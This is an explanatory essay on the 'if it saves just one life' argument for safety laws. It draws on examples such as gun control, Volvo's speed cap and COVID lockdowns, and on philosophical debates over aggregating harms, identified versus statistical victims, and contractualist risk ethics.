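# The "If It Saves Some Lives, It's Worth It" Argument: When Lifesaving Justifies Restricting Liberty

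## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

The lives-saved argument, best known in the form "if it saves just one life, it's worth it", is a common defence of laws and rules. People who use it claim that a measure will prevent some deaths and that this justifies the restriction it imposes. They have defended seat-belt and helmet laws, speed limits, gun controls, smoking bans, lockdowns and vaccine mandates this way. The argument involves two old debates in moral and political philosophy. One is about how to compare a death with smaller losses to many other people. The other is about what a state may force a competent adult to do, and goes back at least to John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. The debates are separate enough that a person can agree on how many lives a law will save and still think the law wrong.

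### The argument in use

On 16 January 2013, a month after a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, President Barack Obama announced 23 executive actions on gun violence. Obama (2013), in *Remarks On Signing 23 Executive Actions to Reduce Gun Violence*, granted that no set of laws could prevent every such killing, but said that if there was "even one life that can be saved" the country had an obligation to try. He repeated the line later that week in his weekly address, the White House's *Now Is The Time to Take Action Against Gun Violence*. That is a fairly modest conclusion, since it leaves open which measures to try and what to give up for them. A month later he made a stronger claim. Davies and Harrigan, in *The "If It Saves Just One Life" Fallacy*, quote a tweet in which Obama wrote that saving even one life from gun violence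 would be "worth it", which is a claim about drawbacks as well as benefits.

Volvo Cars used nearly the same words in 2019, when it announced that it would limit the top speed of all its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph). Its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that the limit was no cure-all but was "worth doing if we can even save one life". He treated saving a life as enough to justify the cap. But he also wanted a public conversation about whether carmakers have the right, or perhaps the obligation, to install technology that changes how their customers drive, and he said that the company had no firm answer.

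On 20 March 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo ordered much of New York State to shut down to slow the spread of COVID-19. The Office of NY Governor Andrew Cuomo's *Governor Cuomo Announces the "New York State on PAUSE" Executive Order* sets out the order, which closed every non-essential business from the evening of 22 March and cancelled non-essential gatherings of any size, including parties and celebrations. Cuomo called it the most drastic action the state could take. He then said, according to Rev's transcript, *Andrew Cuomo Orders New York "On Pause"* (2020), that "if everything we do saves just one life I'll be happy".

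Some opponents of safety laws give an equally simple reply. In April 1985 the Washington State Senate debated a bill to make seat belts compulsory. Senator Kent Pullen conceded that belts would save lives but opposed the bill. "There is something more important than life itself," he said, and that was freedom. Like people who use the lifesaving slogan, Pullen put one value first without asking how much of the other was at stake. The amount matters because having to buckle a seat belt is a much smaller loss of freedom than having a state's shops closed.

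A critic writing in The Aquila Report, a religious news site, complained that Samuelsson's remark "isn't really an argument at all" but an assertion that makes anyone who doubts it look happy to see people die. This seems right as a description of the slogan. The speaker gives one reason and a conclusion, and leaves the listener to fill in the rest.

### The four premises

In full, the argument needs something like this:

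1. The measure prevents deaths.
2. What the measure costs is liberty, convenience or money.
3. The lives outweigh that cost.
4. Nothing else forbids the measure.

Therefore the state (or the company) may impose it.

The first three premises together establish that the measure does more good than harm. The fourth is there because many people believe that some actions are wrong even when they do more good than harm, and without it the conclusion does not follow.

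**Premise 1** is a factual claim that speakers often take for granted, and Volvo's cap shows why they shouldn't. Autocar's *The logic behind Volvo's 112mph speed limit* points out that 112 mph is above the legal limit in every country except Germany, and quotes Malin Ekholm, the head of Volvo's safety centre, conceding that the cap will not end speeding. If hardly any Volvo driver was going to exceed 112 mph, the cap saves hardly anybody. A measure can also cause deaths, for example by delaying people on their way to hospital. Premise 1 therefore depends on the number of net lives saved, meaning the deaths a measure prevents minus the deaths it causes.

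The lives saved are nearly always statistical lives. A statistical life is one expected death avoided, with no known beneficiary. If a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million drivers, it will prevent ten deaths a year on average, but nobody can say beforehand whose deaths it will prevent, and usually nobody can say afterwards either. An identified victim is a known person who will die without help, such as a miner trapped underground.

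Campaigners often attach a person's name to a statistical benefit. In June 2026 Colorado's governor signed Magnus' Law, which concerns breath tests at the scene of serious crashes and honours Magnus White, a 17-year-old whom a driver hit and killed in 2023 (KOAA News 5, *'This law is for everyone'*, 2026). That November, *Lawmakers Unveil 'Louisa Law' To Regulate Dangerous Drivers and Vehicles* (MilNeil, 2026) described a Massachusetts proposal that grew out of bills Louisa had worked on herself. Campaigners were working on it with her family. Cuomo, in the shutdown briefing, named the rules for elderly and ill New Yorkers "Matilda's Law" after his mother. None of these people is an identified victim in the strict sense. No law can now save Magnus White, and nobody knew that Matilda Cuomo would die without the rules. The name makes the benefit easier to picture, but the people who stand to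 gain remain unknown. Whether that should change how much their lives count is a question about premise 3.

In **premise 2**, much depends on what counts as a cost. Liberty here means having options that nobody forcibly closes or penalises, and autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgement. The two usually go together, but one can be reduced without the other. If a health agency exaggerated a danger to keep people at home, it would leave their liberty intact because it closed no option, but it would damage their autonomy by steering them with a false belief. A ban on an activity that someone never cared about removes an option but makes almost no difference to how that person lives. Anyone who counts all of this as "inconvenience" will find premise 3 easy to accept. The premise is harder to accept if losing an option is a distinct kind of loss, and harder still if there is no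 common scale for weighing that loss against a risk of death.

**Premise 3** makes the comparison. It usually requires aggregation, which means adding up benefits or burdens across different people to compare the total with another person's loss, such as a million short delays with one death. To test the premise, we can ask whether any number of small inconveniences can outweigh a life and, if so, how to set a rate between them, as governments do when they put a price on reducing a risk.

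People who seem to be disagreeing about facts are sometimes disagreeing about this premise. Britain's Covid inquiry concluded that locking down too late in March 2020 led to 23,000 additional deaths in the first wave. The columnist Charles Amos, in *Covid inquiry is a reminder that freedom matters*, rejects the inquiry's judgement because he denies that the government should have broadly sought to minimise loss of life. The figure of 23,000 bears on premise 1, but Amos's objection would stand even if the figure were exactly right, because he disputes how much preventing those deaths matters compared with freedom.

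**Premise 4** covers everything that might rule a measure out after the weighing is done. The clearest example is a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including saving lives. In a 1985 debate on seat belts in the Nebraska Legislature, a speaker imagined a harmless tablet that would make people safer drivers, and a law compelling every driver to take it twice a day. By the same reasoning that supporters of belts were using, the law would save 20,000 lives a year, yet the speaker thought it "unthinkable" that a state legislature would pass it. Since the tablet does no harm and the number of lives is large, anyone who still objects to the law probably thinks that the state may not dictate what adults swallow, whatever the benefit. Someone could also object simply because they give the intrusion great weight, which would make it a premise 3 objection. The example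 doesn't distinguish these two objections. Many who believe in side constraints add a threshold, an amount of harm at which the constraint no longer applies.

Another candidate is the harm principle, Mill's rule that society may use power over a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. A citizen opposing a seat-belt bill made a similar argument in a letter kept in the Alaska Legislature's committee files for 1987–88. The citizen wrote that people should be free to choose as long as the choice "does not adversely affect the rights of others", and that those who leave a belt off affect only themselves. The first claim is moral, while the second is factual and needs to be checked separately, because it depends on who bears the risk. Mill's rule also sets only a minimum condition. A law that prevents harm to others can still be a bad law if it prevents too little harm to justify the burdens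 it imposes.

A measure that fails Mill's test is usually paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's liberty, against their will, for their own good. A law that requires seat belts only to protect the wearer is paternalistic towards a driver who would rather not wear one. A lockdown is mostly a different case, because an infected person can infect others. Cuomo made this point when he told New Yorkers that "what I do will affect you and what you do will affect me". Obama similarly affirmed the individual right to bear arms, but said that his proposals could respect it while keeping an irresponsible few from doing massive harm, and argued that the freedom to live as one wishes brings an obligation to let others do the same. Both men were defending premise 4, although people mostly remember their speeches for premise 1.

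Premise 4 can also fail when a less restrictive alternative exists. Many lawyers and philosophers hold that a state must use the least restrictive means, the measure that limits liberty least among those that achieve the aim. On that view, a rule that saves many lives and imposes a tolerable burden is still unjustified if a less restrictive rule would save as many.

### Three versions of the argument

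Most of the confusion comes from premise 3, which speakers understand in at least three ways.

- **Any life:** saving any life justifies any restriction.
- **Fewest deaths:** the right policy is the one that leaves the smallest total number of deaths.
- **Enough lives:** this restriction saves enough lives to justify what it costs.

An invented rule shows how much they differ. Suppose a country is considering a nightly curfew on private cars, lasting until 5 am, and officials know its effects exactly. The deaths it causes are those of patients who reach hospital too late.

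| Curfew starts at | Deaths prevented a year | Deaths caused a year | Net lives saved | Hours of driving lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 30 | 2 | 28 | 10 million |
| 9 pm | 60 | 20 | 40 | 100 million |
| 6 pm | 80 | 90 | −10 | 300 million |

All three curfews pass on the any-life version, because each saves somebody. Even the 6 pm curfew passes, although it kills more people than it saves. Repealing the 6 pm curfew also passes, because repeal would save 90 people. We therefore can't use the any-life version to choose between a rule and its opposite when both save lives.

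The fewest-deaths version does require a particular curfew, the one at 9 pm, because it saves the most lives on net. Under this version, choosing the midnight curfew instead would be a mistake, because twelve more people would die each year. The 90 million extra hours of driving lost under the 9 pm curfew don't affect the result, and even 900 million wouldn't, unless losing them caused deaths.

The enough-lives version also needs a rate of exchange between liberty and lives. Suppose people would give up at most one million hours of driving to prevent one death. The midnight curfew takes away about 357,000 hours for each net life saved (10 million divided by 28), so it passes. Moving the start to 9 pm saves twelve more lives but takes away 90 million more hours, or 7.5 million per life, so the curfew should start at midnight. A person whose rate was 300,000 hours would reject even the midnight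 curfew, and a person whose rate was ten million would accept the 9 pm start. They could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the law. The example also makes the comparison easier than it is by measuring liberty in hours of driving, which treats a nurse's trip to a night shift and an aimless drive as the same loss. And somebody who thinks that free movement is a side constraint might reject all three curfews whatever the figures were.

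Cuomo's speeches in 2020 moved between these versions within weeks. One week after the "just one life" remark, he said that the way to make a decision is "the benefit and the burden", and listed the burdens on daily life, movement and the economy (Rev, *Andrew Cuomo New York Coronavirus Briefing March 27*, 2020). That is the enough-lives version. On 5 May he used two versions in a single speech (Cuomo, *Rush Transcript*, 2020). He said that staying closed and reopening quickly each had a cost, and that the real decision was where to strike the balance. He then declared a human life "priceless, period" and said that his reopening plan had no trade-off in it. The plan was to reopen, watch the rates of transmission, hospitalisation and death, and stop if they went up. But the plan did involve a trade-off, because reopening at all meant accepting some additional risk of infection in return for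 work and ordinary life.

In *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown*, Director and Freiman call the second version "Minimize Lives Lost" and cite as an example another of Cuomo's lines, that the first order of business was to save lives "Whatever it costs". They reject the principle and then look for the strongest case a defender of lockdowns could make. They arrive at a form of the enough-lives version that puts the burden of proof on the state. In this form, there is a moral presumption against restricting movement, work and assembly, and the benefits must be large enough to defeat it. They doubt that the lockdowns met that standard, but they accept that a restriction could.

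Switching between the any-life and enough-lives versions helps speakers on both sides. A politician can use the emotional force of the any-life version and, when somebody objects, retreat to the enough-lives version, which is much easier to defend. Critics can rebut the any-life version and leave the enough-lives version unanswered. Davies and Harrigan observe that a national speed limit of five miles per hour would save far more than one life and that nobody wants it. This is a good reply to the slogan, but it has little bearing on whether background checks for gun buyers save enough lives to justify the burden, and Obama could have proposed the checks without using the slogan.

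A seat belt bill in Washington State is an ordinary example of the argument made without the slogan. Some years after Pullen's speech, Senator Mary Margaret Haugen sponsored the bill to let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a belt. According to HeraldNet, she spoke of a sister-in-law who was left quadriplegic by a crash after failing to buckle up one morning, and supporters also said that belt use had risen by an average of 17 per cent in 17 other states that had made similar changes. An opponent could dispute that figure (premise 1), accept it but say that the extra lives were not worth the additional police power (premise 3), or say that an adult's seat belt was none of the state's business (premise 4). Evidence that answers one of these objections may not answer the others.

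## Is one life worth more than any amount of convenience?

The any-life and fewest-deaths versions of the argument both depend on the assumption that no amount of lost time, comfort or pleasure can outweigh a death. Cuomo's "priceless, period" is the popular expression of this view. If it is true, nobody needs to work out how much convenience would justify a death, because no amount would.

In *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown*, Director and Freiman argue against the assumption that one life is worth more than any amount of convenience by listing policies it would require. Governments would have to lower speed limits dramatically. They would have to fit every steering wheel with a spike to make drivers more careful, as the economist Gordon Tullock sarcastically proposed. They would also have to take all the tax money they spend on museums, parks and research grants for philosophers and use it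 to fight malaria abroad. Director and Freiman suspect that few people would accept any of these policies.

The examples aren't equally good. Someone might reject the spike because they doubt it would save lives, since a careful driver could still die on it when another car hit hers. Very low speed limits restrict liberty, so a person could oppose them under premise 4 and still think that lives outweigh convenience. The museum example avoids both problems, because spending the money on malaria would save lives without forbidding anyone to do anything, and the public would lose mostly enjoyment. Anyone who would keep the museums open seems to think that enough enjoyment can outweigh a life. They could reply that a state owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, but then the money could go to hospitals at home. It would be consistent to accept the conclusion and close the museums, though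 few people who use the slogan seem to hold that position.

Director and Freiman also point out that people risk their own lives for pleasure when they take Sunday drives and holiday flights. This matters less for policy, because risking your own life doesn't give you the right to risk someone else's. They answer that people accept a 65 mph limit knowing that they could be killed themselves. That answer works only if we judge policies by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die.

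### Values that people call infinite

Many people say that life has infinite value, yet they put lives at some risk for convenience when they drive to the shops. Director and Freiman explain this using *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values* (2000), in which the psychologists Baron and Leshner report seven small experiments on "protected values", the values that people refuse to trade for any benefit, however large.

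In the first experiment, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or removing dying patients' organs without their consent, and asked whether great enough benefits could make each one acceptable. On average they answered "never" 57 per cent of the time. When she asked them to try to think of a benefit that would justify the action, they managed it for about half of those answers but withdrew only about one "never" in ten. In the fourth experiment, which had a better control, some subjects had to look for counterexamples to half of the items. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and hardly changed on the others (46 per cent before, 47 after).

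The sixth experiment is the most relevant to laws about risk. Forty-nine people imagined being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits ranged from cheaper American wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the harms included a fatal allergy in one in a million people who ate it. Baron and Leshner varied the probability of each benefit and harm. Some people insisted that a particular harm was unacceptable at any probability. But when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, those same people approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases. At a 1 in 10 chance of harm, they approved it in 7.5 per cent. If they had given the harm infinite weight, its probability should have made no difference, because even a small chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

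Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", but their experiments are fairly weak evidence about the value of life. Most subjects were students, and most items concerned things like forests, dolphins and child labour. Most counterexamples that people found in the fourth experiment traded lives for lives or species for species. Someone who would let one person die to save ten hasn't conceded that convenience can outweigh a life, since anyone who wants the fewest deaths would make the same choice. Baron and Leshner also acknowledge that people may treat very small probabilities as zero, which would be a mistake about risk, not about what a life is worth. Even a clear inconsistency doesn't settle which judgement to give up, since someone who realised that Sunday drives put lives at risk could stop taking them and still believe that no convenience is worth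 a life.

### From one death to many headaches

A philosophical argument might settle what the experiments can't. Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) starts with a case meant to be a problem for consequentialists, who think an act is right if no alternative has better results. A vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. Most of us think the killing would be wrong however many people have headaches. The natural way for a consequentialist to agree is to hold that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, but Norcross argues that this is false.

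He begins with minor harms. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but one sprain is surely not worse than billions of headaches, so enough headaches outweigh a sprain. In the same way, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle. Norcross thinks we can continue like this through worse and worse injuries until we reach some kind of mutilation, enough cases of which outweigh one death. Read from the top, the chain is:

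- 1 death is less bad than n₁ mutilations.
- n₁ mutilations are less bad than n₂ cases of some lesser injury.
- (further steps of the same kind)
- nₘ₋₁ sprained ankles are less bad than nₘ mild headaches.

"Less bad than" seems transitive, meaning that if A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C. It follows that one death is less bad than some finite number of mild headaches.

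The number nₘ may be enormous. If the chain has ten steps and each step requires a thousand times as many victims as the one before, nₘ is 10³⁰, while only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. So even if the argument is sound and refutes the claim that a life outweighs *any* amount of convenience, a life might still outweigh every amount that a real policy could produce. Someone could accept every step and still want much lower speed limits.

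To resist the conclusion, we have to reject a link or give up transitivity. The obvious link to reject is the first, on the ground that death is a special kind of loss. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which is very hard to believe.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey breaks the chain lower down, arguing that a harm that wrecks someone's life project is worse than any number of harms that don't. Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, objects with the case of Bob, who wants to become a trombonist but takes up the flute, his second choice, because the noise gives him terrible headaches. If Dorsey is right, Bob's disappointment is worse than a million people having severe migraines for a month, as long as the migraines leave their projects intact. Schönherr rejects this, and he seems right to. Moving the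 break somewhere else wouldn't help much, because the harms on either side of it will always be nearly alike.

The argument also has a logical gap, because even if enough of some slightly lesser harm can outweigh any given harm, the chain may not connect headaches to death. John Broome, whose point Schönherr reports, observes that a series of harms could keep getting worse and still approach a limit short of death, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 keeps rising but never passes 1. Schönherr regards this as a technical fault, because one can write out a finite chain. His own runs from death to a serious migraine seven days a week, then six days, then five, and ends with one barely noticeable headache that lasts a minute. The lower part is convincing. But he abbreviates the chain, leaving out the steps between death and the daily migraine, which are the ones that somebody who thinks death is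 special would dispute.

Giving up transitivity also creates a serious problem. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver can choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. Suppose that the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death. Then whichever option the driver picks, a better one was available. The philosopher Larry Temkin is willing to give up transitivity because of a similar chain, which starts with two years of torture and ends with a very long, mildly annoying hangnail. Norcross calculates that the lives in Temkin's example would have to last over 32 million years. Two years would be the same fraction of such a life as 2.6 minutes is of an ordinary one, and he doubts that our intuitions about lives like that are reliable. Intuitions about 10³⁰ headaches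 are open to the same doubt, including the intuition that they could never outweigh a death.

### The 50 mph limit

Norcross's second argument is more useful here because it concerns a policy that a government could adopt now. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that a national speed limit of 50 mph would save many American lives each year, and he describes the benefit of higher limits as convenience. Yet most people think the country has no duty to impose such a limit, a belief Norcross calls "lives for convenience". When some readers told him he had persuaded them to support the limit, he replied that they should then consider 40 mph, 30 mph and a ban on private cars.

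He then looks for a difference that would make it acceptable to let people die on the roads for convenience but wrong to kill somebody to cure headaches. He considers eight and rejects them all, though his replies vary a good deal in quality.

Norcross argues convincingly that deaths from a higher speed limit matter no less because nobody can name the victims. He imagines a disaster in New York that leaves a handful of survivors. In one version the governor has soldiers record the survivors' names and then kill them, and in the other he drops a hydrogen bomb so that nobody will ever know who they were. The second is no better than the first. The deaths would still matter even if there were no fact about *which* people a higher limit kills. Norcross describes two condemned prisoners and a computer that will choose one of them at random to be spared. An official unplugs it, and both die. The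 official has caused somebody's death, even though there is no answer to which prisoner would have lived. These cases don't address how small a risk each driver runs.

The next three differences all involve something like consent. Perhaps the victims chose high limits through their elected representatives, benefited from fast roads, or accepted the risk when they got into a car. Norcross answers that only about 39 per cent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and that speed limits were not a campaign issue. This is irrelevant, because a law can have democratic authority over people who didn't vote. His invented Texan law, under which the state executes two people picked at random from the electoral roll, would have been a better reply, because no majority could make such a law acceptable.

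On benefit, Norcross says that some victims never gain from high speed limits, such as pedestrians and people killed by traffic pollution. He adds that our view of the headache case wouldn't change if the person who dies had her own headache cured first. That is true, but she would be getting a terrible bargain. A driver who saves hours every year for a tiny extra risk may be getting a good one, and Norcross doesn't address that case.

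His reply about accepted risk is better. Children die on the roads without having chosen to travel, and many adults have no other way to reach a shop or a doctor. Most people know this and still don't want a 50 mph limit, so they can't think higher limits are permissible only because the victims accepted the risk.

The objection that higher speed limits might in principle cause no extra deaths is easier to dismiss. We wouldn't think it any better to kill someone to cure headaches if the method were Russian roulette with one empty chamber in a thousand.

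Many people would have started with the two remaining differences. A government that allows fast driving kills nobody and intends no deaths, whereas the headache case involves deliberate killing. Norcross replies with a dilemma. If killing is worse than letting die only by some finite ratio, then a large enough number of cured headaches will justify a killing. If killing is worse without limit, then killing one person is worse than letting everybody die. To show that the second option is absurd, he imagines a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth unless Jane shoots and kills the absent-minded Dick, which she clearly may do.

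A third option is that the rule against killing gives way when enough *lives* are at stake, but never for headaches. Jane's case doesn't count against that position, because she trades one life for billions of lives. Norcross has another case, which removes both killing and intention. Fred is hurrying to catch a train with a cure for a whole town's headaches when he passes a drowning baby. If he stops, he will miss the train. Nearly everybody thinks he must stop, however big the town is. So the difference between killing and letting die can't fully explain why people reject trading a life for headaches.

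The lives-saved argument is about whether the state must prevent deaths, so people who use it don't need to take a view on killing. The important part of Norcross's argument for them is the premise about the 50 mph limit. If a country may decline to impose that limit for the sake of convenience, then some amount of convenience outweighs some deaths. It is still puzzling why Fred may not make the same trade.

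### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known case on Fred's side of the puzzle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones, who works at a television station, has had an accident in the transmitter room. Equipment has fallen on his arm, his hand is crushed, and he is receiving very painful electric shocks. We can't free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching a World Cup match that has another hour to run. Jones's injury won't get any worse if we wait, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, whether one million people are watching or a hundred million.

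Jones isn't dying, so if the viewers' pleasure can't outweigh an hour of his pain, it presumably can't outweigh a life. Scanlon's explanation is that each viewer has only a trivial complaint, and no single person suffers the combined loss. But the number of people affected seems to matter when the harms are closer in size, and Scanlon suggests that we add up smaller harms only if they are serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one.

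Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims* (2014) turns this suggestion into a principle, which other philosophers call limited or partial aggregation. Each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. On this principle, we should satisfy the relevant claims with the greatest total strength. We should therefore prevent paraplegia in a large enough number of people rather than save one life, but save that life rather than relieve any number of headaches.

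Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a test for whether a claim is relevant. Suppose you face a smaller harm, a stranger faces a greater one, and you can prevent only one of them. You are morally allowed to favour yourself to some extent, and if you could permissibly save yourself, your claim is relevant. You may let the stranger die to save yourself from paraplegia, although saving the stranger would be admirable, but you may not do so to avoid a headache.

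Many people share these judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over a life but that no number of headaches should. Another 31 per cent would save the life in both cases, and only 4 per cent said that enough of either should take priority. He admits that the sample probably over-represents people who were already interested in the question. He also describes public outrage in Oregon in 1990, when officials setting priorities for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor Americans, recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for fatal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness.

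Defenders of limited aggregation can accept each link in Norcross's chain as a choice between two options and still reject his conclusion. But their view implies that the right choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody will take. Voorhoeve supposes that losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If we can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, we should save the fingers. Now suppose we could also choose to save one person from death. The fingers become irrelevant, so we should prevent the paraplegias rather than save the fingers or the one person.

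Critics find this perverse, since it is supposed to express respect for someone we then leave to die. Voorhoeve answers with an analogy. You may refuse to take in an asylum seeker because you want to live alone. But if you have promised your spare room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, though you may give it to the asylum seeker instead of the friend. The analogy shows that an option you don't choose can rule out another, but it is easier to see why a promise would have this effect than why a dying person's claim would.

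Schönherr objects to the test itself. If I may not let a stranger die to cure my headache, it follows that my headache matters much less than her life, but not that it doesn't matter at all. It could have a tiny weight, too small to outweigh her life by itself, that still adds to the weight of other people's headaches. Voorhoeve needs the weight to be exactly zero, and Schönherr argues that he assumes this without showing it. This is probably the most serious objection to the test, because a critic can accept everything Voorhoeve says about conflicts between two people and still add up the headaches when there are millions.

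Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, similarly complains that Scanlon appeals to relevance without explaining what makes a harm relevant. But Zhang still accepts limited aggregation, and tries to supply the missing explanation by arguing that a trivial interest stops counting altogether when it competes with somebody's survival.

### Limited aggregation on the road

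Suppose, with invented figures, a country with 30 million drivers raises its speed limit from 50 to 70 mph. Each driver saves four minutes a day on 250 days a year, or nearly 17 hours, and 500 more people die each year. In total, drivers gain 500 million hours, or a million for each death, which is more than the roughly 700,000 hours in an 80-year life. Someone who adds up the hours could therefore defend the higher limit, although it would be odd to treat an hour less in the car as equivalent to an hour more of life.

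Under limited aggregation, the total doesn't matter. The 500 people who will die have the strongest claims, and each driver's competing claim is to 17 hours a year. Nobody may let a stranger die to save 17 hours, so the drivers' claims are irrelevant and the limit must stay at 50. The same reasoning supports lowering it to 40, and then to 30. It stops only when slower traffic seriously harms particular people, such as a patient whose ambulance comes too late or a worker who can no longer reach the only job in the area. Voorhoeve makes a similar point about public health services, which treat minor ailments partly because a few colds turn into dangerous lung infections. But the stopping point would probably be well below the limits most people now accept.

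A defender could count each driver's time over a lifetime. Over 40 years, four minutes a day amounts to about 28 full days. It is less obvious that morality requires someone to give up four weeks to save a stranger, so this claim might be relevant. But the result then depends on the length of time we choose, which the principle doesn't specify.

The more promising defence is to compare risks. If all the victims are drivers, the higher limit gives each driver an additional 1 in 60,000 chance of dying in a year, in return for 17 hours saved. Neither is trivial compared with the other, so we may add up both across all drivers, and the total benefit might outweigh the total risk. Scanlon himself relies on a similar contrast when he argues that we may build new transmitting towers to give viewers a better picture, even though some workers will predictably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, if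 we take reasonable precautions.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses small risks to argue the opposite, that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five of them on average. He also says it is better for the five million to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. By transitivity, one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Many countries have more than five million people, so the objection that no real policy could involve so many people doesn't apply.

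To block this argument while still allowing the 70 mph limit, defenders of limited aggregation need to explain why a risk of death spread over millions of people should count as millions of small claims, when everybody knows it will lead to about 500 deaths. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) accepts limited aggregation but argues that even a tiny risk of death must be relevant when it competes with somebody's certain death. If the reason is that a person who runs the risk may die, it is hard to see how four minutes a day could be relevant to that risk either, and the 70 mph limit is again hard to justify.

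## Does it matter that nobody knows whose life will be saved?

We can describe the higher speed limit as causing 500 deaths a year or as adding a tiny risk for each driver. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes the case for a lower limit look much stronger.

### Known and unknown victims

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas. He predicted that "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". But he thought few people would weep or reach for a chequebook if they heard that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would get worse and slightly more patients would die avoidable deaths.

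In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Robert Frank writes that communities often spend millions of dollars to save a trapped miner but refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save one life a year on average. According to Frank, Schelling didn't think this was irrational, because abandoning a known person in distress is quite different from running a small risk on the road yourself. That may explain why a community would pay extra for a rescue, but it doesn't show that a death on a road without a guardrail is a smaller loss. Norcross's example of the governor who bombs the survivors so that nobody will learn their names is a good reason to think it isn't.

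Measuring how much people favour identified victims is hard because a named victim usually comes with a photograph and a story, and people may be responding to those. Small and Loewenstein (2003) left out both in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*. In their laboratory study, people were more willing to compensate somebody who had already lost money than somebody who was about to lose it, although they learned nothing personal about either person. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already chosen the family that would benefit.

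Later work suggests the effect is small. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identification explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly in studies with a single victim, or with features such as a photograph of a poor child and a request for money. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* explains that researchers have tended to confuse a preference for identified victims with a preference for one victim over a group, so some of the effect may not be due to identification.

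*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that when people learned about the bias toward identified victims, they gave less to those victims and no more to statistical ones. But Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no such bias to begin with, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Sympathy and callousness*.

The strength of people's preference for saving known victims can't settle whether it is justified, because a strong preference could be a prejudice and a weak one could still have a good reason behind it.

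### Judging a policy by each person's prospects

One possible reason comes from contractualism, the moral theory that Scanlon defends in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Contractualists hold that an act is right only if we can justify it to every person it affects. They compare individual people's complaints, never adding them up, and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. This is why they would switch off the transmitter for Jones.

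Contractualism is harder to apply when nobody knows how things will turn out. If somebody is going to die, ex post contractualists count that person's complaint at full strength, even though nobody can yet say who it will be. Ex ante contractualists weigh each person's complaint by their risk, so a person with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying has a complaint a thousandth as strong as that of someone certain to die. Scanlon first took the ex post view, but Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes that Scanlon changed his position and credited an early version of an article by Johann Frick.

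That article, Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), is the best-known defence of the ex ante view. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so we should expect about a thousand deaths. Ex post contractualists have to choose the paralysing vaccine, because at least one child will almost certainly die otherwise, and that child's complaint is stronger than any child's complaint about a paralysed leg.

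Frick asks what we would choose for a single child. Rüger uses the example of a girl named Ann, and values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 (0.999 × 10), so anybody who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell each of them, including those who die, that we did what was best for them at the time. We couldn't say this if a vaccine were certain to save 999,000 children and fail a thousand others already identified by their genes. Frick would therefore reject that vaccine in favour of the paralysing one, although no more children would die with it than with the risky one he accepts.

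Aaron James also defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, groups him with Frick because both judge a policy by the prospects it gives people rather than by how their lives turn out.

For a permissive rule, such as a higher speed limit, a person's prospects are better with the rule if

*b* > *p* × *L*

where *b* is the benefit she can expect from it, *p* is the added probability that she will die, and *L* is what she would lose by dying. Take again the invented country where raising the limit from 50 to 70 mph saves each driver about 16.7 hours a year and adds a 1 in 60,000 risk of death. Suppose for now that only drivers die. If we measure *L* in hours of remaining life, the result depends on how old the driver is and on how much better it is to be out of the car than in it.

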